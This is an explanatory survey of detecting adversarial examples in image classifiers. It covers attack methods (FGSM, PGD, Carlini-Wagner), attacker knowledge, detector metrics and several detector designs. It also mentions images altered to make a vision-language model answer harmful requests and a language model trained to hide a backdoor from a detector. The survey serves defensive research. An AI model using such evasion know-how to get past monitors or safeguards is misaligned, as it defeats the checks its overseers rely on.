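# Detecting adversarial examples, and why detectors often fail on new attacks and differently trained models

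## What an adversarial example detector does and how it is tested

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives a wrong answer. In the standard case, the attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a neural network that had recognised the object now names a different one, often with high confidence. Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-authors demonstrated such attacks in 2013, and researchers have since found them for malware, speech and text. Most work on defences still uses images, because the size of a change to an image is easy to measure.

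An adversarial example detector is a rule or a model that decides whether a system should accept or refuse an input. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, count detection as one of three kinds of defence. The other two are hiding the gradients that attackers need and training the classifier to classify altered inputs correctly. Researchers turned to detection largely because correct classification was proving so difficult and detection looked easier. Whether it is easier remains in dispute.

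### The perturbation budget

An adversarial example is a meaningful concept only if the alteration is limited. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image into a uniform grey. The usual definition therefore limits the change to a perturbation budget, written ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example for an ordinary input x if the distance between them is at most ε and the classifier misclassifies x′.

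The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, also written 8/255, lets the attacker change every pixel by up to about 3% of its range. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend their use, arguing that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too.

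### The attacks that recur

Four attacks appear often in the literature on detection, and all of them use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training reduces the loss L, which is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The attacker uses the gradient to work out how the loss would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

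$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived FGSM from linear models. If a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of average size m and sums the results, then shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn. The budget limits only the change to each value, so the change in the total grows with n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 can change the total by about 96 times the average weight size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence (the probability it gave its chosen class) of 97.6%.

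The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats the step with a smaller size α and clips the image back into the budget each time, starting from the unaltered image:

$$x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x'_k, y))\}$$

On 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, FGSM halved a network's accuracy even when it could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. Raising that limit to 32 reduced accuracy only slightly further. BIM, which takes many small steps, made finer changes that fooled the network more often without destroying the picture.

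Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, begins at a random point within the budget and may restart from many such points:

$$x'_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x'_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x'_k, y))\right)$$

S is the set of allowed changes, and Π moves the result to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget this is the same as clipping, so PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random start. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

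The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) drops the fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. In the ℓ2 version of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker picks a wrong class t and searches for the change δ that solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

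Z stands for the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The first term keeps the change to the input small. The second falls as the score of class t rises relative to the highest other score. The constant c balances the two terms. The attack finds c by binary search, because a value that is too small leaves the label unchanged and one that is too large makes the change bigger than necessary. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once t is barely ahead. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until t leads by that margin, so the attacker can choose how confident the classifier will be in the wrong label.

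FGSM, BIM and PGD stop after a set number of steps, whether or not they have fooled the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues warn of this but still call every output an "adversarial image". A detector's test set that follows this convention contains altered inputs that the classifier still gets right. Refusing one of these inputs is a success if the goal is to spot attacks, but needless if the goal is to prevent errors.

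### Natural and adversarial training

A naturally trained classifier has seen only ordinary data. Its training lowers the average loss on those inputs, and nothing in that goal concerns the slightly altered neighbours of each image. Adversarial training changes the goal. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

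The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network to alter a batch of ordinary images, then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals.

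In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, using seven PGD steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a naturally trained network, and 45.8% of images after a 20-step PGD attack. Later versions of the method do better.

How much adversarial training protects a network depends heavily on which attack generates the training inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of ordinary and FGSM losses, which cut the error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM inputs with a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of alterations FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

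### Accepting, refusing and the cost of refusal

A typical detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The score may come from the pixels, from activity inside the classifier, from the classifier's output probabilities, or from an auxiliary model, which can be separate from the classifier or attached to it. If the detector accepts the input, the system returns the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the system returns no class and passes the input to a fallback. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the classifier and detector together as a single function that outputs either a class or ⊥, which means refusal. This notation also fits designs without a separate detector, such as a classifier with one extra class for adversarial inputs.

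The harm from refusing an input depends on what the system can do instead. A service that screens uploaded photographs can send refused images to human reviewers, but this takes up the reviewers' time and makes honest users wait. An attacker who mainly wants to disrupt the service could send altered images just to fill the reviewers' queue. A car's vision system has only a fraction of a second to respond, which is too little time for human review. Formal measures capture little of this. Tramèr's definition treats refusing an unaltered input as an error equal to misclassifying it, and gives no penalty for refusing an altered input.

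### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017) consider three levels of knowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and looks for inputs that fool the classifier and pass the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how it was trained, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data and attack that instead. The resulting inputs often work against the original too, since an input that fools one model frequently fools another.

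Access to the classifier is separate from knowledge of the detector, but "white-box" can refer to either. In the first sense, a white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker has neither and must query the model or attack a substitute. This access can make attacks considerably more effective. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 50.0% of seven-step PGD inputs computed on its own weights, and 64.2% of those computed on an independently trained copy. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper, like many others, uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows the detector, even though its zero-knowledge attacker also has full access to the classifier. A claim that a detector catches "white-box PGD" may therefore describe an attacker who never tried to evade the detector.

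Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, avoid the confusion by listing the attacker's knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the detector separately. The term "gray-box" is also ambiguous. Aldahdooh and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the training data but not the architecture, while Xu and colleagues use it for an attacker who needs full access to the classifier to train a generator of adversarial examples, but no longer needs the classifier afterwards.

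An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called adaptive. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an unaware attacker as "an absolute bare-minimum" that is no evidence of security against later attacks. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, much like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly argues that a credible defence should assume the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can make queries.

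### Measuring a detector

*RAID* (2020), a paper on a randomised detector, defines the two basic measures in the usual way. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the trade-off between them. Carlini and Wagner note that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never refuses an ordinary input, but worthless if it refuses nearly everything. They ask researchers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole curve of one rate against the other as the detection threshold changes.

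The area under that curve, or AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can hide how a detector performs at the low false positive rates that matter in use. For example, a detector that ranks 90% of attacks above every ordinary input and scores the rest no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.95 and catches about 90% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A detector that ranks 5% of ordinary inputs above every attack and the other 95% below every attack has the same AUROC but catches no attacks at that false positive rate.

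All these figures are averages over a fixed collection of inputs, whereas an attacker can try many alterations of one image and needs only one to pass. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Robust accuracy with detection measures this worst case. In Tramèr's notation, with f for the classifier and detector together, it equals

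$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

The system scores on a test input only if it accepts and correctly classifies the unaltered version, and either refuses or correctly classifies every altered version within the budget. A detector that refuses everything therefore scores zero. Suppose a system accepts and correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered images, and an attacker finds an accepted, misclassified version of 500 of those 900. The robust accuracy with detection is then at most 40%. Running attacks gives only an upper bound because a better attacker might succeed on more images, and checking every possible alteration is usually infeasible.

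Neither kind of measure reflects how rare attacks are. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. For every 10,000 inputs it receives, it refuses an average of 0.95 attacks and about 500 ordinary inputs. Attacks make up about 0.2% of the refusals, so a human reviewer would open more than 500 refused inputs for every attack found. Catching every attack would leave that share at about 0.2%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary inputs, the original detector would look excellent because 95% of its refusals would be attacks.

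### Four views of detection

Researchers differ on what a detector can rely on. Some hold that attacks leave a measurable trace, in the pixels or in the network's internal activity, that ordinary inputs lack. Others rely on a second model to flag suspicious inputs that the classifier alone would accept. One can also argue that the system should refuse any input its classifier is likely to get wrong, whether or not an attacker made it. Tramèr argues that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, so a striking claim for a detector deserves as much suspicion as an equally striking claim for a classifier.

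## The view that adversarial inputs leave a measurable trace

A classifier learns from a limited set of ordinary inputs. On one view of detection, an attack has to push an input away from anything resembling that set, and this shift will be measurable in some statistic of the input or of the network's internal activations. A detector can then use that statistic to flag the attack without any change to the classifier.

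Four detectors from 2017 and 2018 established this approach. Unless stated otherwise, their first results come from tests against zero-knowledge attackers, who did not know about the detector. These results show how strong the trace was before attackers tried to hide it.

### Why an attack should leave a trace

A small colour image has 3,072 values, and almost every way of setting them looks like static. Photographs take up a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often model this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface changes a picture in meaningful ways, for example by turning a cat's head or gradually making the cat into a dog.

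Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) base their argument in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* on this model. An attack changes the network's answer but not what a person sees. Moving the input along the surface would change what the picture shows, so they reason that the attack must move it off the surface.

Their comparison with random noise is the best support for the argument. For each attacked image, they added random noise of similar size to another copy of the original. If their statistics reflected only that the pixels had changed, the two copies would score about the same. One statistic measures how densely training images surround an input in the network's internal representation. For the CW attack, this density was lower for the attacked copy than for the noisy copy in 97.5% of cases on MNIST and 90.4% on CIFAR-10. An attacker chooses the direction of the change for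 its effect on the classifier, and this leaves a trace that random noise mostly doesn't.

The argument has two gaps. Classifiers get some unaltered photographs wrong, so their class boundaries are slightly misplaced, and a small move along the surface could also cause an error. An input can also leave the surface without affecting the statistic that the defender measures, a problem that Feinman and colleagues acknowledge. An attacked input that ends up far from the training images of its new class is easy to spot. One that ends up close to them has a normal density, although its label may be unstable if it's also near the boundary between classes. The hardest case is an input in a "pocket", close to the wrong class's images and far from any boundary.

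### Density and uncertainty

To measure density, Feinman and colleagues use the activations of the network's last hidden layer, written φ(x), because they expect the classes to form simpler shapes there than among the raw pixels. If the network assigns input x to class t, the detector compares φ(x) with the activations of every training image x_i in that class:

$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

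A training image adds almost 1 to the sum if its activations are very close to those of x, and almost nothing if they are far away. The bandwidth σ determines how close is close enough. If σ is too small, ordinary inputs can fall into gaps between training images, where the estimate is low. If σ is too large, the estimate is nearly the same for all inputs.

The second statistic is meant for inputs near a boundary. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Feinman and colleagues leave it on and run each input through the network T = 50 times, with different units missing each time. If ŷ_j is the list of class probabilities from run j, the uncertainty is the variance across runs:

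$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \hat{y}_j^{\top}\hat{y}_j - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \hat{y}_j\right)^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \hat{y}_j\right)$$

If all 50 runs give the same output, U is 0. If half assign probability 1 to one class and the other half assign probability 1 to another, U is 0.5.

Neither statistic requires attack examples, though the second requires a network trained with dropout. The combined detector does require attack examples. It is a logistic regression, which here uses a weighted sum of the two statistics, and its weights were fitted to training images altered by all the attacks in the study. The paper's abstract describes the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm", which is true of the two statistics but not of the detector used for the main results. With all attacks pooled, that detector reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10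 and 0.902 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

An attacker can make uncertainty fall instead of rise by changing when the attack stops. Feinman and colleagues ran BIM in two ways on CIFAR-10. When they stopped it at the first wrong label, 83.4% of the attacked images had higher uncertainty than the originals. When they let it run well past that point, only 4.0% did. By then the attack had moved the images so far into the wrong class that the 50 runs agreed on the wrong label more firmly than they had agreed on the right one. A detector that refused only inputs with high uncertainty would have accepted most of these images. Density, however, fell in 98.8% of them, which is a good reason to use both statistics.

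### The dimension of an input's surroundings

Kernel density cannot always distinguish an adversarial point from an ordinary one. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two artificial points that have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The ordinary point's neighbours lie roughly along a line, while the adversarial point's neighbours spread out in many directions.

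Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this difference. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions the factor is 2 to the power m, so the rate of growth reveals the dimension. LID applies the same idea to data by counting how quickly neighbours accumulate as the distance from an input grows. If r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours, the estimate is

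$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose an ordinary input has five neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Dividing each distance by the largest gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51, −0.22 and 0, and their average is −0.65. The estimated dimension is 1/0.65, or about 1.5. Suppose an attacked input has neighbours at distances 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. The average distance is 3 in both cases, so a detector that used only average distance could not distinguish the two inputs. But the logarithms in the second case average −0.13, which gives an estimated dimension of about 7.7. Neighbours that all lie at nearly the same distance indicate a high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

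Ma and colleagues give two reasons to expect high values for adversarial inputs. An attacker can usually change every pixel, so the change can use all the dimensions of the input space, not just the few that photographs vary along. An attacked input also tends to have neighbours from more than one class, and those neighbours together span more dimensions than images of any single class.

At each layer of the network, the detector uses the activations to find the input's 20 nearest neighbors (30 on SVHN) among 100 ordinary training images, and estimates the LID from their distances. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers, counting the input, so each image had 26 estimates. A logistic regression, which has to be trained on attack examples, combines these into one score. In a layer-by-layer test on CIFAR-10, the LID of attacked images became distinguishable only in the later, fully connected layers,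 and the difference was clearest at the final output.

Ma and colleagues trained and tested the detector on one attack at a time. On CIFAR-10 it reached an AUROC of 0.989 against CW, while density and uncertainty combined reached 0.938 on the same network. They used the attacks' default settings and presented the work as a proof of concept. They also tried one informed attack, which searched for a small change that also lowered LID. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images in each dataset, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* soon reported a different attack that succeeded.

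### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise each class by its average activations. Their detector assumes that the activations f(x) of each class form a Gaussian cloud around a mean μ_c, and that every cloud has the same shape, given by a covariance matrix Σ. The score of an input is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means a more ordinary input:

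$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much ordinary inputs vary in it. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 10 units from the mean in the second feature is one standard deviation away, which is unremarkable, and its squared distance is 1. An input 10 units from the mean in the first feature is ten standard deviations away, and its squared distance is 100. Under Euclidean distance, the two inputs would be equally unusual.

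The Gaussian assumption is motivated by the form of a standard classifier's last layer. If the activations for each class were Gaussian with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities would have exactly the form that this layer computes. But the layer can also work well on other activations, so its success doesn't show that they are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues therefore tested the assumption indirectly, by assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. This was about as accurate as the network's own output, so the means and the covariance capture most of what the classifier uses.

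Two further steps improve the score. The detector first changes the input slightly in the direction that raises M(x), much as FGSM changes an input to raise the loss. Lee and colleagues found that this makes abnormal inputs easier to separate from ordinary ones. The detector then computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum, Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). Early layers often did better than the last one against DeepFool, an attack that moves an image towards the nearest class boundary in small steps. LID's signal, by contrast, was clearest at the end of the network, so which layers to check depends on the statistic.

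The class means and the covariance can be computed from ordinary training data alone, but the layer weights α_ℓ come from a logistic regression on attack examples. When fitted and tested on CW with a ResNet, a common type of image network, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.958 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.822 for LID. With weights fitted to a different task, the same score also detected images of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, with an AUROC of 0.991. This fits the idea that attacked images and plainly foreign ones are both far from the training data.

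The table gives the first AUROC results for all three detectors on CIFAR-10. Where a BIM cell has two numbers, the first is for attacks that stop at the first wrong label and the second is for attacks that continue past that point. The JSMA attack changes a few pixels by a large amount.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | 0.722 | 0.811 / 0.954 | 0.915 | – | 0.922 |
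| LID (Ma and colleagues) | 0.824 | 0.825 / 0.998 | 0.959 | – | 0.989 |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues, ResNet) | 0.999 | 0.996 | – | 0.916 | 0.958 |

The rows do not form a ranking, because each team attacked a different network. For example, LID had an AUROC of 0.989 against CW on CIFAR-10 when Ma and colleagues tested it on a 12-layer network, but Lee and colleagues measured 0.822 on the ResNet and 0.801 on a DenseNet, another common design. They had fitted LID to CW examples each time, so an unfamiliar attack can't explain the drop. The networks differed, and the attack settings may have too. Density scored only 0.559 in the ResNet test, but Lee and colleagues had paired it with the classifier's confidence instead of dropout uncertainty.

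### Changing the input and comparing the answers

The detectors above measure where an input lies in relation to the training data. Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi introduced in 2017, measures how much the classifier's output changes when the detector simplifies the input. It assumes that losing some fine detail doesn't change the classifier's answer for an ordinary photograph, but that the wrong answer for an attacked image depends on small pixel changes that simplification removes.

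A squeezer is any operation that removes detail. One kind rounds each pixel to a small number of brightness levels, and another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The detector runs the classifier on the original input and on each squeezed version q_j(x), and takes the largest disagreement between the two sets of class probabilities p:

$$s(x) = \max_j \; \|p(x) - p(q_j(x))\|_1$$

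If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before squeezing and 0.2 and 0.8 afterwards, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The highest possible score is 2.

Most pixels in MNIST's scanned digits are almost pure black or white, so rounding each pixel to one of those two values can remove much of an attack. An FGSM attack with a budget of 0.25 turns a black pixel (value 0) dark grey at most, and rounding makes it black again. Only pixels that were already grey, along the edges of the strokes, can round to the wrong value. Colour photographs contain many intermediate values, so rounding removes less of the attack and also destroys more detail in the image.

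A defender can set the threshold for feature squeezing without attack examples, by choosing a value that, say, only 5% of ordinary images exceed. Xu, Evans and Qi reported high detection rates against the leading attacks of the time, but Ma and colleagues already list feature squeezing among the defences that optimisation-based attacks can at least partly evade.

A detector from November 2025 hides parts of the image instead of simplifying all of it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small mask across the picture and run the classifier at each of n positions. If p_ij is the probability of class j with the mask in position i, the score is the average entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

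$$H(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\right)$$

With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 1, and a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of about 0.08. Li and colleagues reason that attacked images lie close to a class boundary, so covering a small area is enough to change the prediction. They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with nine standard attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and report an accuracy above 62% in most cases and 96.5% at best. With equal numbers of attacked and original images, guessing would give 50%, so the weaker results are not far above chance. The reasoning also has the same weakness as dropout uncertainty, because an attack that pushes an image well past the boundary can make the wrong answer very stable.

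### Statistics of the image alone

Defenders can also look for the trace without using the classifier they are protecting. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each image by 51 numbers. Nine summarise its spatial frequencies, which separate fine detail from broad shapes, and 39 describe how sharply brightness changes and in which directions. Two more cover edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image is from a reference set of ordinary images. A small conventional classifier, trained on attack examples, then decides whether to refuse the image. Because the detector does not use the internals of the network it protects, the defender can place it in front of any image classifier.

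When training and testing used the same attack, the best version classified 99.75% of images correctly for FGSM, 99.85% for PGD and 99.70% for CW. Half the images in each test set were attacked, and none of the attacks targeted the detector. Yang and colleagues also tested images altered to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests. Larger changes leave a clearer trace in the pixels, so accuracy on these images rose from 86.8% when each pixel could change by at most 16/255 to 94.8% when the limit was 64/255.

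Yang and colleagues offer two theorems to explain these results, but neither gives much support to the general claim, so the evidence for the method is its test scores. The first theorem states that an attack changes the 51 numbers by at least as much as it changes two of them. That is true of any list of numbers, and it holds even if the attack changes none of them. The second states that a straight line can separate an attacked image from its original. The proof uses a new line for each pair of images, but a detector needs one rule that separates attacked images in general from ordinary ones.

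### Changing the weights

Most detectors of this kind use activations, but an attacker may be able to find an input that causes the wrong answer while keeping the activations normal. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani avoid activations for this reason in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (April 2026). Their method tests whether the network reaches its answer for a new input in the same way as it does for inputs the defender already trusts. They designed it mainly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a network during training, but also tried it on adversarial examples.

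The detector starts from the trained weights and makes thousands of small random adjustments to them, staying close to the original values. After each adjustment, it records the network's loss on every trusted image. It does the same for the new input x, treating the network's original answer ŷ as the correct one, because the true label is unknown. It then calculates how closely the losses rise and fall together:

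$$\mathrm{Det}(x) = \mathrm{Agg}_{z_i}\; \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Corr is the correlation across all the adjusted weights w, and Agg combines the results for the trusted images z_i, for example by averaging them. Suppose the network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. An adjustment that weakens its response to wings will raise the loss on both the trusted aeroplane photographs and a new, genuine one. If something other than wings made the network classify an input as an aeroplane, different adjustments will change the loss on that input, and the correlation will be low.

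Lyons Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low correlations. A planted backdoor must not damage the network's performance on ordinary inputs, or the network's owner would notice. The backdoor should therefore depend mostly on directions in which the weights can change with little effect on ordinary answers. This argument fits backdoors better than adversarial examples, because an attacker making an adversarial example leaves the weights unchanged and searches for an input that the network gets wrong.

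On a ResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.982 against PGD and 0.972 against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Its AUROC was lower against FGSM (0.880) and Square (0.888). Square makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses only the classifier's outputs to decide which changes to keep.

These four results come from a version of the detector that needs the whole test set at once. It correlates all the inputs with one another, places similar ones close together on a map, and scores each input by its distance to the ten nearest trusted images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say this version probably does better partly because abnormal inputs resemble one another and form groups. The scores may not apply to a live system, where a single attacked image would have no such group around it. They also tested a version that handles inputs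 one at a time in their backdoor experiments, but they give no adversarial-example scores for it.

The method is slow compared with a single run of the network. With 2,000 adjustments, it took about 0.12 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor. With 250, it took about 0.015 seconds and gave similar results on a backdoor test. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on adversarial examples as preliminary. Their method found the backdoor every time in a language model they had trained to hide it from a different detector, a Mahalanobis detector. But they report no test in which an attacker altered an image to fool the classifier and raise the correlation score at the same time.

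## The view that a second model should flag suspicious inputs

Each detector in the previous section depends on a statistic that its designers chose, so it misses any attack that doesn't change that statistic. The alternative is to train a second model to tell attacked inputs from ordinary ones and learn which differences matter. Supporters of this approach argue that a network can combine thousands of weak clues that nobody would think to write down as a formula. They also argue that an attacker must now find a single input that fools both models.

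The designs below start with a detector that is part of the classifier and move towards models that share less and less with it.

### An extra class for attacks

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) first used a hand-chosen statistic in a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of data come from the same source. On MNIST, the test reliably distinguished FGSM images from ordinary ones in batches of 50, but it needed batches of 100 for JSMA, which changes only a few pixels. It failed even with batches of 500 against an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average. The test also can't identify which inputs in a batch are attacks, so Grosse and colleagues next used the classifier itself to detect them.

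One proposal gave the classifier an extra output class for adversarial inputs. Researchers first trained an ordinary network and made adversarial versions of its training images. They then trained a new network on two parts ordinary images to one part adversarial images, labelling every adversarial image as the extra class. The system rejects any input that the new network assigns to that class.

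They tested the design by attacking the new network directly. On MNIST it rejected 99.78% of FGSM images at a budget of 0.2, and slightly more at larger budgets. It rejected 83.76% of JSMA images and misclassified 16.22%. The attacks' different targets may partly explain this gap. FGSM only pushes an image away from its correct class, so the image can easily land in the extra class. In these tests JSMA always targeted an ordinary class, so it was already steering images away from rejection. The network also rejected 0.5% of ordinary images, and its accuracy on them fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

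The network's success depended on which attack it was trained on. After training on FGSM alone, it rejected only 9.63% of JSMA images and misclassified the rest, but after training on JSMA, it rejected 96.6% of FGSM images at a perturbation budget of 0.275.

Results on other kinds of data were mixed. For a classifier of Android malware, the extra class made almost no difference to FGSM, which fooled the network about 92% of the time before and after. JSMA still succeeded too, although it had to change up to 5.8 features of a program instead of 2.3. The same classifier was much harder to fool with attacks computed on a substitute model. On medical data with five features, a logistic regression with an extra class misclassified 87.2% of FGSM inputs at the largest budget, while a small neural network misclassified 0.7%. Grosse and colleagues attribute the logistic regression's high error rate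 to its limited capacity, as it can only produce straight boundaries.

### A small network that reads the hidden layers

Adding a class means retraining the classifier. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, avoid this by freezing the weights of a classifier trained on ordinary images and attaching a small network to one of its hidden layers. This network receives the activations at that layer and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. They train it on the original training images and an equal number of adversarial copies.

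On CIFAR-10, FGSM and BIM could change each pixel value by at most 1 to 4 out of 255, depending on the budget. The detector was still more than 80% accurate on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate on those that cut it below 10%. A middle layer worked best for FGSM and BIM, and a later one for DeepFool. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) puts a detector on every hidden layer and combines their outputs, which avoids having to choose a layer. Its accuracy across four attacks averaged 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another.

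Metzen and colleagues argue that a detector can work only if an attack changes images in a regular way. Many different changes would fool the classifier on any given image, and if an attack produced them haphazardly, the detector would have no pattern to learn. Their results suggest that each attack they tested produces a consistent pattern, and that similar attacks produce similar patterns. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM but 61% accurate on the ℓ2 version of DeepFool. A detector trained on the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool was at least 81% accurate on all five attacks tested.

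A detector can also fail to learn a pattern that is present in its training examples. On the same photographs, a detector trained on a small-budget ℓ2 attack did no better than chance, but one trained on a larger-budget version of that attack was 78% accurate on the small-budget version.

### A separate classifier for attacked images

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, use a detector that is entirely separate from the classifier. It is an ordinary image network that takes raw pixels and classifies each image as attacked or unattacked. It was over 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN when tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on.

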